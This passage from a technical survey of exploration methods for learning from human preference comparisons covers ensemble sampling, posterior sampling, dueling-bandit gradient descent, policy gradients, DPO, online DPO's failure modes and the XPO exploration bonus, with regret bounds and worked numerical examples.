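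Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, reduced the required ensemble size to order d log T, with regret of order (d log T)^(5/2) √T. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, then proved that an ensemble of order d log T achieves regret of order d^(3/2)√T, the same rate as Thompson sampling. But the constants are large, and the theorem requires at least 2,000 d log(T/δ) models, which is about 244,000 for d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

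Janz and colleagues prove that an ensemble of at most d/2 models can fail. On some problems, its regret is at least T/4 with probability at least one half. In these problems the learner may choose any point in a ball, so it always chooses one in the direction of the selected model's estimate. The initial estimates span at most d/2 dimensions. Each observation adds information only along the direction the learner chose, so all later estimates stay in the same subspace. If half of the squared length of θ* lies outside that subspace, the learner can never collect more than 71% of the best reward.

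*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduces the sufficient ensemble size to order d log d + d log log T. Its algorithm gives every model fresh noise whenever the design matrix has changed substantially, which limits how long an unlucky set of models can affect the choices. Ignoring constants, the sufficient size for d = 10 and T = 10,000 falls from 92 models to 45.

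When the learner chooses from K options in each round, Hwang and Oh also improve the regret bound to order d√(T log K). With 4,096 features and lists of 16 responses, this is about 38 times smaller than d^(3/2)√T. But the proof requires that the lists not depend on the learner's earlier choices. Language-model training doesn't meet this condition, because the policy that generates the candidate responses has learned from earlier answers.

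### Assumptions that fail for language models

All these ensemble theorems assume that the reward is linear in known features, and most also assume numerical feedback. Hwang and Oh list an extension to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. However, its ensemble must grow in proportion to the number of arms, which is impossible when every possible response is an arm.

A shared backbone also hides some uncertainty. If it gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one almost the same features, all the heads will score them almost equally, and the algorithm will treat the pair as uninformative even though people would clearly prefer one of them. Training the backbone along with the heads can separate the two proofs, but it changes the features of every earlier comparison, so the old design matrix no longer describes what people have tested.

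*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, keeps its backbone fixed and trains only an ensemble of heads. It leaves the effect of a smaller ensemble or backbone to future work. The linear problem above would require more than 2,048 models for 4,096 features. But 100 heads could still work on a language model, because the lower bound concerns one particular action set, and the differences between the responses a model writes may depend on far fewer features.

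The proof that Thompson sampling is occasionally optimistic also requires a policy that is nearly optimal for the drawn reward. In practice, algorithms choose the best response from a short list of sampled responses. Like the finite lists of Das and colleagues, this list may contain no good response. The forced exploration of Phan and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because a response chosen uniformly from all strings of 100 tokens is almost certain to be gibberish.

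### A guarantee for one algorithm, an experiment with another

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) presents Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). PSPL starts with N existing comparisons from a rater who may be careless or have an inaccurate idea of the true reward. In each of K further episodes, it draws two reward vectors and two models of the environment from the posterior and pairs each reward vector with a model. It computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies once and gets a comparison of the two trajectories. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

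Agnihotri and colleagues prove the guarantee for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, assuming that PSPL can sample from the exact posterior. For a fixed number of existing comparisons, the final policy's shortfall is at most of order

√(S² A H³ / K),

up to logarithmic factors, with problems drawn from the prior. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, reducing this bound to 1 takes about 320 million episodes, ignoring constants.

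The full bound also contains a factor √p, where p is an upper bound on the probability that a policy estimated from the existing comparisons alone is poor. For 100 comparisons by an almost error-free rater, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But p depends only on the number of comparisons and on quantities that determine how often the rater errs. One hundred copies of the same comparison would therefore give the same p as 100 varied ones, despite leaving most of the environment untested. This part of the guarantee seems to need a coverage condition that the theorem does not state.

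Exact sampling is already difficult for PSPL's linear reward, because a Gaussian prior multiplied by logistic probabilities is not Gaussian. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore run a different algorithm, Bootstrapped PSPL, which the regret theorem doesn't cover. For each draw, it keeps each existing comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75, and shifts the prior by random noise. It then finds the most probable parameters given the kept comparisons and the shifted prior, and uses them as if they were a posterior sample.

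In two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, Bootstrapped PSPL had lower regret than the optimistic algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues and an earlier posterior-sampling method. PSPL had an advantage over the optimistic algorithm because it began with 1,000 existing comparisons, while the optimistic algorithm began with none. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested PSPL on image generation with a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences. They left out the optimistic algorithm because its confidence sets would be too large, and they report that PSPL reached higher final rewards than the other posterior-sampling method on sample prompts.

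### From better reward models to better policies

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied Thompson sampling to comparisons between language-model responses. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, picks each of the two responses according to its probability of being the best, as estimated by an epistemic neural network. This method needed far fewer comparisons than passive exploration to reach a high level of performance. However, the experiments trained only the reward model on the comparison results. The language model that wrote the candidate responses stayed the same, so a better reward model could not make it write better ones.

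SEA, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains both a reward model and a policy. It puts an ensemble of reward heads on a frozen backbone, draws candidate responses from the current policy and chooses the one that a randomly selected head scores highest. For users of a live service, SEA repeats the procedure with another random head to choose the second response, so that both are likely to be good. For paid annotators, it chooses the second response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The policy then learns from the human answers and from additional comparisons that randomly selected heads label.

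Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising online posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They combined each size with three losses that train a policy directly on comparisons: DPO, IPO and SLiC. In all nine combinations SEA had a higher win rate than training on a fixed dataset or learning online with passive exploration. With DPO it needed two to five times fewer comparisons. XPO, an exploring method, and APL, another active method, did somewhat better than passive exploration with the smallest model, but not with the largest.

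In further tests at 1 billion parameters, SEA's active selection improved the policy, and adding comparisons labelled by the heads improved it further. The strategy for live services produced the best responses during training, while the strategy for paid annotators gave the best final policy. Choosing only for uncertainty gave the worst responses during training and a slightly weaker final policy than the annotator strategy. In most of these experiments, a separate reward model both labelled the comparisons and evaluated the final policies. Unlike people, it always labelled the same comparison the same way. Liu and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o-mini in place of human annotators.

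### Asghari and colleagues

A team at Google DeepMind then ran a larger experiment. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on 200,000 prompts that included writing, coding, mathematics and science. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators' choices using the Bradley–Terry model. They compared four algorithms:

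| Algorithm | Source of the compared responses | When the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | After all labels |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy, random pairs | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy, most uncertain pairs | After every 64 labels |

The information-directed algorithm draws 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs. It has 100 heads, and each predicts the probability that one response in a pair will win. The algorithm requests a comparison of the pair for which these predictions vary most. For one prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, it paired "positive" with "Neutral". The predictions varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing about which content people prefer.

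Asghari and colleagues' algorithm uses all the heads together to measure how uncertain each choice is, and its rule for choosing pairs doesn't favour responses with high rewards, so it is not plain Thompson sampling. The rule is closer to the one Das and colleagues use for finite lists, but Asghari and colleagues also update the policy that writes the candidates. They don't prove a regret bound for the algorithm.

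The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. Exploration does not account for all of this tenfold reduction, because the periodic and online algorithms also did much better than the offline one.

Ablations show that the online algorithm depends on its reward model and on what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The best version they could find without a reward model improved on offline training but fell well short of the online algorithm. In the basic update, a response's training signal is its predicted probability of winning minus ½. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so a response with a 70% chance of winning receives +0.2 and its rival −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number ε to both signals, making their sum 2ε instead of zero. Without the nudge, performance collapsed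 after a number of batches. Stopping earlier or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate.

The other algorithms used a linear reward head. Asghari and colleagues report that replacing it with a small neural network did not help those algorithms, so it is less likely that the information-directed algorithm won just because its reward head was more flexible.

They also project that one million labels would achieve what offline training achieves with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure, they fitted the curve 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b) to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extrapolated both curves. They extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of labels at its last measured point.

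It is also uncertain how much of the measured gain would remain with human annotators. The simulated choices follow one fixed reward, whereas people disagree with one another. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned its quirks would score well. Agnihotri and colleagues consider active learning with online preferences infeasible in practice, because companies usually collect labels in fixed batches. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels would take over 300 rounds of training and annotation. Replicating the results of Asghari and colleagues would take some guesswork, because they used an internal set of prompts and chose not to publish enough detail. Liu and colleagues released the code for SEA.

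Asghari and colleagues report that the uncertainty heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. They give no running times, but their design allows a rough count of generated responses. For every 64 labels, the online algorithm draws 16 responses to each of 64 prompts to choose comparisons, and another 16 to each to train the policy. If the information-directed algorithm does the same, 20,000 labels require about 640,000 responses. Offline training with 200,000 labels requires 400,000 responses for the comparisons, and another 400,000 if it trains the policy on each prompt once. By this count, the information-directed algorithm reaches the same win rate with slightly fewer generated responses, though the count leaves out the computation for training the policy, the reward model and its 100 extra heads.

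## What can gradient methods guarantee when they do not explore deliberately?

A gradient method keeps one current policy, estimates which small change would improve it, and makes that change, so it needs neither a confidence set nor a posterior. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) does this using only comparisons. Its example is a search engine that scores each document by a weighted sum of d features. To compare two weight vectors, the engine mixes their rankings on one results page and records which ranking's documents the user clicks.

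Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare the current weights w with the perturbed weights w + μu, where μ is a small number.
3. If the perturbed weights win, move w a short step in the direction u. Otherwise leave w where it is.

If a step would leave the permitted region, the algorithm takes the nearest point inside it.

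If v(w) is the users' utility, then with the logistic curve, whose slope at zero is ¼, the perturbed weights win with probability of about ½ + (μ/4)⟨∇v(w), u⟩. The steps produced by the ½ cancel on average because u and −u are equally likely. This leaves an average movement of μ/(4d) · ∇v(w) step lengths, which points uphill. With d = 10 features, μ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the average movement is 0.0025 step lengths per comparison, while about half of all comparisons move w a full step in a nearly random direction. A larger μ strengthens the signal but makes the slope measurement less accurate, because it covers a wider area.

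Yue and Joachims balance the two effects by making μ shrink like T^(−1/4). The expected regret is then at most

2√(26RdL) · T^(3/4),

up to a factor that tends to 1. R is the radius of the permitted region and L is the largest slope of the win probability. They measure regret in win probability and add up both compared points. For R = 1, d = 10 and L = ¼, the bound is 16T^(3/4). Regret per round cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 67,600 comparisons, and it guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after 676 million. Each round takes very little computation: d random numbers, one addition and a projection.

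The proof needs a strictly concave utility on a convex region, so the utility can have only one peak. Even then, the win probability against the current point is not concave everywhere, because the logistic curve flattens. Yue and Joachims show that it is concave among points better than the current one, which is enough for the proof.

In simulations with 50 weights and five different utilities, the average regret was between 0.33 and 0.76 at the default perturbation size, compared with about 1 for a random point. On the two utilities for which this comparison is plotted, the algorithm did about as well as versions that observed exact win probabilities instead of single answers.

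### Faster rates for better-behaved utilities

Later work improved the rate by making stronger assumptions about the utility function. A utility is smooth if its gradient changes gradually, and strongly concave if it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, assumes both and obtains regret of order √(T log T), which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

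Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, show that with Bradley–Terry answers, order 1/ε³ comparisons are enough to reach a point within ε of the best if the utility is smooth and concave, and order 1/ε² if it is also strongly concave. Without strong concavity, the theorem guarantees only that some point along the way is within ε. Identifying that point would take further comparisons, because the algorithm receives only comparisons, not utilities.

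The results also cover people who answer less reliably when two options are close in utility. If the better option's win probability exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to the p-th power of the utility difference, the general bounds are 1/ε^(4p) for smooth utilities and 1/ε^(2p) for strongly concave ones. The Bradley–Terry model has p = 1. With p = 3, halving ε multiplies the strongly concave bound by 64 instead of 4.

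In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) let the utility change in every round, as it might when users' tastes drift. They measure regret in utility, both against the best fixed point in hindsight and against a benchmark that moves. For general concave utilities, using the moving benchmark multiplies the regret bound by √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the benchmark travels and D is the diameter of the region. If the benchmark travels 15 times the diameter, the bound quadruples.

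Ignoring logarithms and the number of features, the results are:

| Utility | Regret | Comparisons for an average shortfall of ε | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | T^(3/4) | 1/ε⁴ | Yue and Joachims; Lu and colleagues |
| Smooth or strongly concave | T^(2/3) | 1/ε³ | Lu and colleagues |
| Smooth and strongly concave | √T | 1/ε² | Kumagai; Lu and colleagues |

The method in the last row matches the √T rate of optimism and Thompson sampling without a hard maximisation or a posterior. However, a language model's expected reward is not a concave function of its weights. The number of tuned parameters also matters, because the 1/ε³ bound of Saha and colleagues grows with d², which is about 8 × 10^19 if d counts the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model.

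### Differentiating through the policy

The gradient methods of RLHF avoid this dependence on the number of weights by varying the outputs instead. A language model already produces different responses to the same prompt, and backpropagation computes how to change every weight at once to make a given response more likely. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, uses the identity

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)],

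where the average is over responses y drawn from the policy. It follows from ∇π = π∇log π. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on y, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) is zero. If two responses score 0.7 and 0.4 and the baseline is 0.55, the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. For the KL-regularised objective, the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each score.

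Efroni and colleagues point out that the identity needs only one score for a whole trajectory, so it suits feedback that comes at the end. In RLHF, the score comes from the learned reward model.

Generating text is slow, so PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates. It multiplies each response's advantage (its score minus the baseline) by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It also caps the benefit of changing this ratio. With the common setting of 0.2, a response that scores above the baseline brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. For text, PPO applies the ratio and the cap to each token.

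Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six, including the run. PPO usually involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value network that predicts the baseline. If each has nine billion weights, generating, scoring and learning once from a response of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^14 operations. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of weights, rather than with its square as it would for a Gaussian posterior.

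### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between the rewards of two responses, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. The probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is therefore σ(m*), where m* is the margin

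m = β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

calculated with π = π*. DPO looks for the policy that makes the observed answers most likely, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(m) over all comparisons, with y⁺ as the winner.

Suppose β = 0.1, and the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The margin is then 0.1 × 2 ln 2 = 0.14, so the policy predicts that the winner is preferred 53% of the time. To predict 73%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, it must multiply the original ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by e^10, or about 22,000.

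The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy gives to the wrong answer, so comparisons that it already predicts well have little effect.

For a policy of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β), the margin equals ⟨θ, φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)⟩, so the DPO loss is the convex logistic regression loss for a linear reward. Training every layer of a neural network makes the loss non-convex, as it does for a reward model, but each step still takes little computation. With responses of 1,000 tokens and nine billion weights, one pair takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. A quarter of these are for the reference policy, whose probabilities engineers can store and reuse. Training on a fixed set of comparisons does not require generating new text.

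DPO's formula for the reward can also fail outside language modelling, where chance may affect the reward. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for MDPs in which each action has only one possible result, as when a language model appends a token. Suppose instead that a policy has only one action available, and a coin toss then gives a reward of 0 or 1. People will prefer the trajectory with reward 1, but every policy gives the action probability 1, so the margin between the two trajectories is always zero and DPO predicts a 50% preference.

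Current post-training uses both DPO and policy gradients, sometimes for the same model. Olmo 3, the open model whose training costs Lambert reports, was trained with DPO and then with a policy gradient on automatically checked rewards. The policy-gradient stage uses a variant of PPO without a value network, and its baseline is the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Asghari and colleagues (2026) also use a policy-gradient update, which trains on a predicted probability of winning minus ½.

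### When a flat gradient hides a bad policy

For smooth objectives, standard theory guarantees that gradient methods approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not necessarily good. With noisy but unbiased gradients, finding a point where the gradient norm is below ε requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps.

Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p = σ(w), where w is a single weight. The gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), and the shortfall from the maximum reward is 1 − p. If p is one in a million, the gradient is also about one in a million, even though the shortfall is nearly 1.

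The same calculation explains why policy gradients can still reach the best policy. If every response to a prompt has its own weight in a softmax, the gradient for the best response y* is

π(y*|x) · (r(x, y*) − J),

where J is the policy's current expected reward. So the gradient can vanish only when the shortfall vanishes, provided that the policy never gives the best response probability zero. The speed depends on π(y*|x). In the example with p, gradient ascent with steps of size 1 and exact gradients takes about a million steps to raise the good response's probability from one in a million to one half.

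Longer tasks can make the starting probability very small. Suppose an episode has 20 binary choices and gives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000 episodes, and the gradient for each choice is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Efroni and colleagues, citing Agarwal and colleagues (2020), warn that the number of samples a policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with the horizon when exploration is hard.

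Learning is easier if training starts equally often at each of the 20 positions along the correct path. Episodes that start at the last position then succeed half the time, which raises the gradient for the last choice to about 0.025, and the policy can then learn the earlier choices one by one. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small MDPs, with exact gradients and a regulariser that keeps every action's probability above zero. The number of steps is polynomial, but it grows with the square of the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. In the example, this ratio is 1 when training starts at all 20 positions and infinite when it starts only at the first.

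Without the regulariser, even good coverage of the states may not be enough. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an MDP in which softmax policy gradient needs at least as many steps as the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). This holds even with exact gradients and a favourable starting distribution. Early in training, the best action in a state can look worse than another because the policy still acts badly in the states that follow. Its probability therefore falls, and recovering from a probability p takes on the order of 1/p steps. In this MDP, these delays build up from one state to the next.

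The natural policy gradient corrects for the flatness by rescaling the gradient. In the two-response example, the rescaling cancels the factor p(1 − p), so w rises by 1 at every step and the good response reaches probability one half after 14 steps instead of a million. But this calculation uses the exact reward of both responses. A learner that estimates the gradient from samples will almost certainly not draw the good response during those 14 steps, so its estimate will contain no information that favours that response.

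None of these theorems bounds the number of human comparisons needed. When PPO trains on a learned reward, it can at best converge to the best policy for that reward. A bound on comparisons must also show that the reward model is accurate on the responses the best policy would give, including responses nobody has compared.

### Comparing policies without a reward model

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) apply the earlier idea of perturbing the weights to policies in general MDPs. Their algorithm perturbs the policy's weights in a random direction and runs the original and perturbed policies. People compare the resulting trajectories, and the algorithm uses their answers to estimate the difference in value between the two policies. It then multiplies that difference by the direction to estimate the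 gradient. The algorithm never fits a reward model, and it works when transitions are random, where DPO's formula fails.

A policy can win most comparisons against another and still have a lower value. Suppose the perturbed policy's trajectory has a reward that is higher by 1 in 90% of pairs and lower by 10 in the rest. Its value is lower by 0.1, yet it wins 66% of comparisons. Zhang and Ying therefore ask several people about each pair and convert the share of votes into a reward difference before averaging over pairs. This conversion takes many votes when one trajectory is much better, because hardly anyone votes for the worse one.

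They prove that the numbers of steps, trajectories and comparisons are all polynomial. However, they guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, which may lie in one of the flat regions described above. Each random direction also gives information about only one dimension of the weight space, so the gradient becomes harder to estimate as the number of weights grows.

Efroni and colleagues conjecture that REINFORCE would need only polynomially many samples if it included an exploration bonus. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) similarly combine policy gradients with an exploration bonus, but learn the reward from comparisons between trajectories. Their algorithm keeps a collection of earlier policies, called a policy cover, and starts policy-gradient training from states that these policies reach. The bonus favors actions that the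 cover has rarely tried. The algorithm has a performance guarantee that requires few comparisons and does not rely on a good starting distribution. The main analysis assumes linear function approximation, and a second version covers neural networks under further assumptions. Xie and colleagues list the method among those that do not allow general function approximation.

### How many comparisons passive exploration needs

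Online DPO, the simplest gradient method that collects its own data, explores only passively. In each round, it uses the DPO loss to fit a policy to all the comparisons so far and draws two responses from that policy, which a person then compares.

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which does not explore deliberately, can fail even with a single prompt and two possible responses. For small β, they construct a reference policy with which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best policy in each of the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 but fewer than two when β = 0.1, so the theorem matters only when the KL penalty is weak.

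The reference policy in the proof gives the better response a tiny probability, so both draws are almost always the same inferior response. Comparing a response with itself gives a margin of zero and a loss of log 2 under every policy, so these comparisons provide no gradient to move the policy away from the reference.

Foster and colleagues state the result in terms of coverage. Even with a small number of features and a fixed target accuracy, online DPO may need at least on the order of

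min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

comparisons, where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The second term is a ceiling on the first. Since no reward is negative, Z(x) is at least 1, and so the best policy cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R_max/β).

Drawing fresh responses from the current policy does not prevent this failure. Many researchers attribute PPO's advantage over DPO on fixed data to these samples, but Xie and colleagues note that both methods fail when the reference policy has poor coverage. PPO can draw many more responses than people label, but its reward model can rate a new kind of response as good only if it generalises correctly from comparisons of other kinds.

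### A response with probability one in a million

Suppose one response to a prompt has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The reference policy gives the rewarded response with probability 10⁻⁶.

With β = 0.1, the coverage coefficient exceeds 21,000, but an algorithm that never finds the good response is still within 0.01 of the best policy's value. The best policy gives that response only 2.2% of the time, and its value after the KL penalty is only 0.002 higher than the reference policy's.

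With β = 0.05, the best policy gives the good response 99.8% of the time, and its value after the penalty is 0.31. The coverage coefficient is now about 998,000, far below the ceiling of e^20 ≈ 485 million. Online DPO draws two responses for each comparison. While the good response's probability stays near one in a million, there is an 18% chance of seeing it within 100,000 comparisons, and an even chance takes about 347,000. At $1 per label, the low end of Lambert's range, those labels cost about $347,000 for one prompt. When the good response does appear, there is a 27% chance that the person rejects it, in which case the update makes it even rarer.

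This calculation depends on the reward being all or nothing. If the reward for the 20 binary choices is instead the share of right choices, the perfect trajectory still has a probability of about one in a million under random choice, and for small β the coverage coefficient is still about a million. But every comparison between two random trajectories now reveals a little about the choices on which they differ. After 20,000 comparisons, logistic regression estimates each choice's effect on the reward, which is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.02. The learner then has an almost 90% chance of identifying all 20 right choices, although it will probably never have seen a perfect trajectory.

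## Can exploration be added to a loss that gradient descent can train?

Online DPO trains a language model with ordinary gradient steps, but it learns only about responses that its current policy samples. Optimism would lead it to try untested responses, but implementing optimism usually means searching a confidence set, which no known method can do reliably for a large neural network. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), instead adds one term to the DPO loss.

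### One extra term

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ_t, from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The next policy is the one that minimises

L(π) = α Σ_s log π(ỹ_s|x_s) − Σ_s log σ(m_s).

Both sums run over all rounds so far, m_s is the DPO margin between the winner and the loser of round s, and α sets the strength of exploration. The first part is the exploration bonus, which lowers the loss when the policy gives less probability to the reference policy's responses, leaving more for other responses. The bonus reuses responses that XPO has already generated, so it adds little computation to a training step. The second part is the ordinary DPO loss, which fits the policy to people's answers.

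To see why this is a form of optimism, rearrange the formula for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x),

where V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the highest value that any policy can reach on prompt x. The log-ratio on the left therefore acts as an implicit reward, measured from the best achievable value. If a policy has a very low log-ratio for an ordinary response, it implies that the best achievable value is far above that response's reward. Among policies that fit the answers equally well, the bonus favours the one that implies the highest achievable value.

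In the previous section's example with β = 0.05, the reference policy gives the only good response with probability one in a million, and the best policy gives the ordinary responses only 0.2% of the time. Since β ln 0.002 = −0.31, this implies a value of 0.31, which is correct.

Now suppose there is only one ordinary response, A, and one good response, B. Online DPO keeps comparing A with itself and needs about 347,000 comparisons for a 50% chance of seeing B. XPO's first comparison is almost certainly also A against A, which makes the DPO part of the loss the same for every policy. Only the bonus then depends on the policy, so the policy that minimises the loss puts as much probability on B as the policy class allows. If that is nearly all of the probability, the second round compares B with A. If B kept losing, the DPO part would eventually outweigh the bonus.

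### What XPO guarantees

Suppose that the policy class Π contains the best policy, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that β|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max. Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons, with a suitable α, the best of XPO's policies has a shortfall of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_Π log|Π| / T),

up to logarithmic factors. Here C_Π is the coverability of the class: the smallest number C for which some distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in Π gives it. The coverage coefficient asks the same of the reference policy, whereas coverability allows any distribution. With two responses, a fair coin covers both, so C_Π is at most 2 even when the coverage coefficient is close to a million. If the good response could be any of N unrelated responses, C_Π is about N, and XPO may have to try them one by one.

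Features make learning faster because comparing two responses also gives information about other responses. For linear softmax policies, which tilt the reference policy towards a linear reward, Foster and colleagues find that the number of comparisons is on the order of d²/ε², where d is the number of features, regardless of coverage. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

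One of those constants, the factor e^(2R_max) in the shortfall, becomes e^(4R_max) in the number of comparisons. If the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, R_max is about 3 and e^(4R_max) is about 163,000. For R_max = 10, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Xie and colleagues consider exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

### The same bonus from the reward side

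Two other groups published similar bonuses in the same week of May 2024. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reward model. It chooses the reward r that minimises ℓ(r) − α J*(r), where ℓ is the logistic loss on the comparisons and J*(r) is the highest value any policy could reach if r were the true reward.

This needs one more condition. Adding 1 to every reward raises J* by 1 without changing any predicted answer, so the bonus could grow without limit and teach the policy nothing. VPO therefore requires the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy π_cal. Averaging the formula for the log-ratio over those responses gives

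J*(r) = −β E[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π_cal,

where π_r is the best policy for r. Minimising ℓ(r) − α J*(r) then means adding αβ E[log π(y|x)] to the DPO loss. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is XPO's bonus with a rescaled α. Changing its sign turns optimism into pessimism, which VPO uses when the comparisons are fixed in advance.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduces SELM, a method that also adds an optimism term to the reward loss and rewrites the result as a loss on the policy. In practice, SELM's bonus lowers the log-probability of reference responses, as XPO's does. Xie and colleagues point out that SELM has no proven bound on the number of comparisons it needs, and that VPO's bound for linear rewards grows exponentially as β shrinks.

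### A loss with more than one valley

XPO's guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the lowest point of its loss in every round. For linear softmax policies, the DPO part of the loss is convex. The bonus contains

log π_θ(ỹ|x) = log π_ref(ỹ|x) + ⟨θ, φ(x, ỹ)⟩/β − log Z_θ(x).

Because log Z_θ(x) is convex in θ, the bonus is concave, and the sum of a convex and a concave function can have several local minima.

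The example with responses A and B shows what can go wrong. Let θ be the implied reward of B minus that of A, restricted to values between −1 and 1. Suppose that B has lost its only comparison with A, that all other comparisons were A against A, and that α times the number of rounds is 1. Leaving out constants, the loss is

log(1 + e^θ) − log(1 + 10⁻⁶(e^(20θ) − 1)).

At θ = 0, where the policy equals the reference policy, the loss is 0.69. Gradient descent from there moves to θ = −1, where the loss is 0.31 and the policy almost never gives B. The loss is lowest at θ = 1, where it is −4.9, but to reach that point the algorithm must climb over a ridge of height 0.95 near θ = 0.52. At the starting point, the bonus contributes a slope of only 0.00002, because its slope is proportional to B's current probability. The bonus therefore has little effect on gradient descent when the policy almost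 never gives the good response, which is the situation it was meant to help with.

A computer can check the whole range of one parameter, but with d features and 100 values for each, it would have to check 100^d points. Reducing β makes the problem harder. As β approaches zero, β log Z_θ(x) approaches the highest value of ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ over all responses, so minimising the loss means searching for the reward and response with the highest optimistic value. Xie and colleagues note that, for a suitable α, XPO's loss becomes the standard optimistic objective in this limit. When β is about R_max or larger, the loss is convex, but then the best policy can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of about e, so there is little to discover.

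When Foster and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for minimising this loss, even with linear softmax policies. The other 2025 papers in this section change the bonus or the choice of comparisons, but none provides such a method. Any bounds they give on regret or the number of comparisons also assume that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly. In practice, engineers take a limited number of gradient steps on a neural network, which these theorems do not cover.

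### Comparisons with the wrong opponent

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can fail even when the algorithm finds the exact optimum, because it may select the wrong pairs for people to compare.

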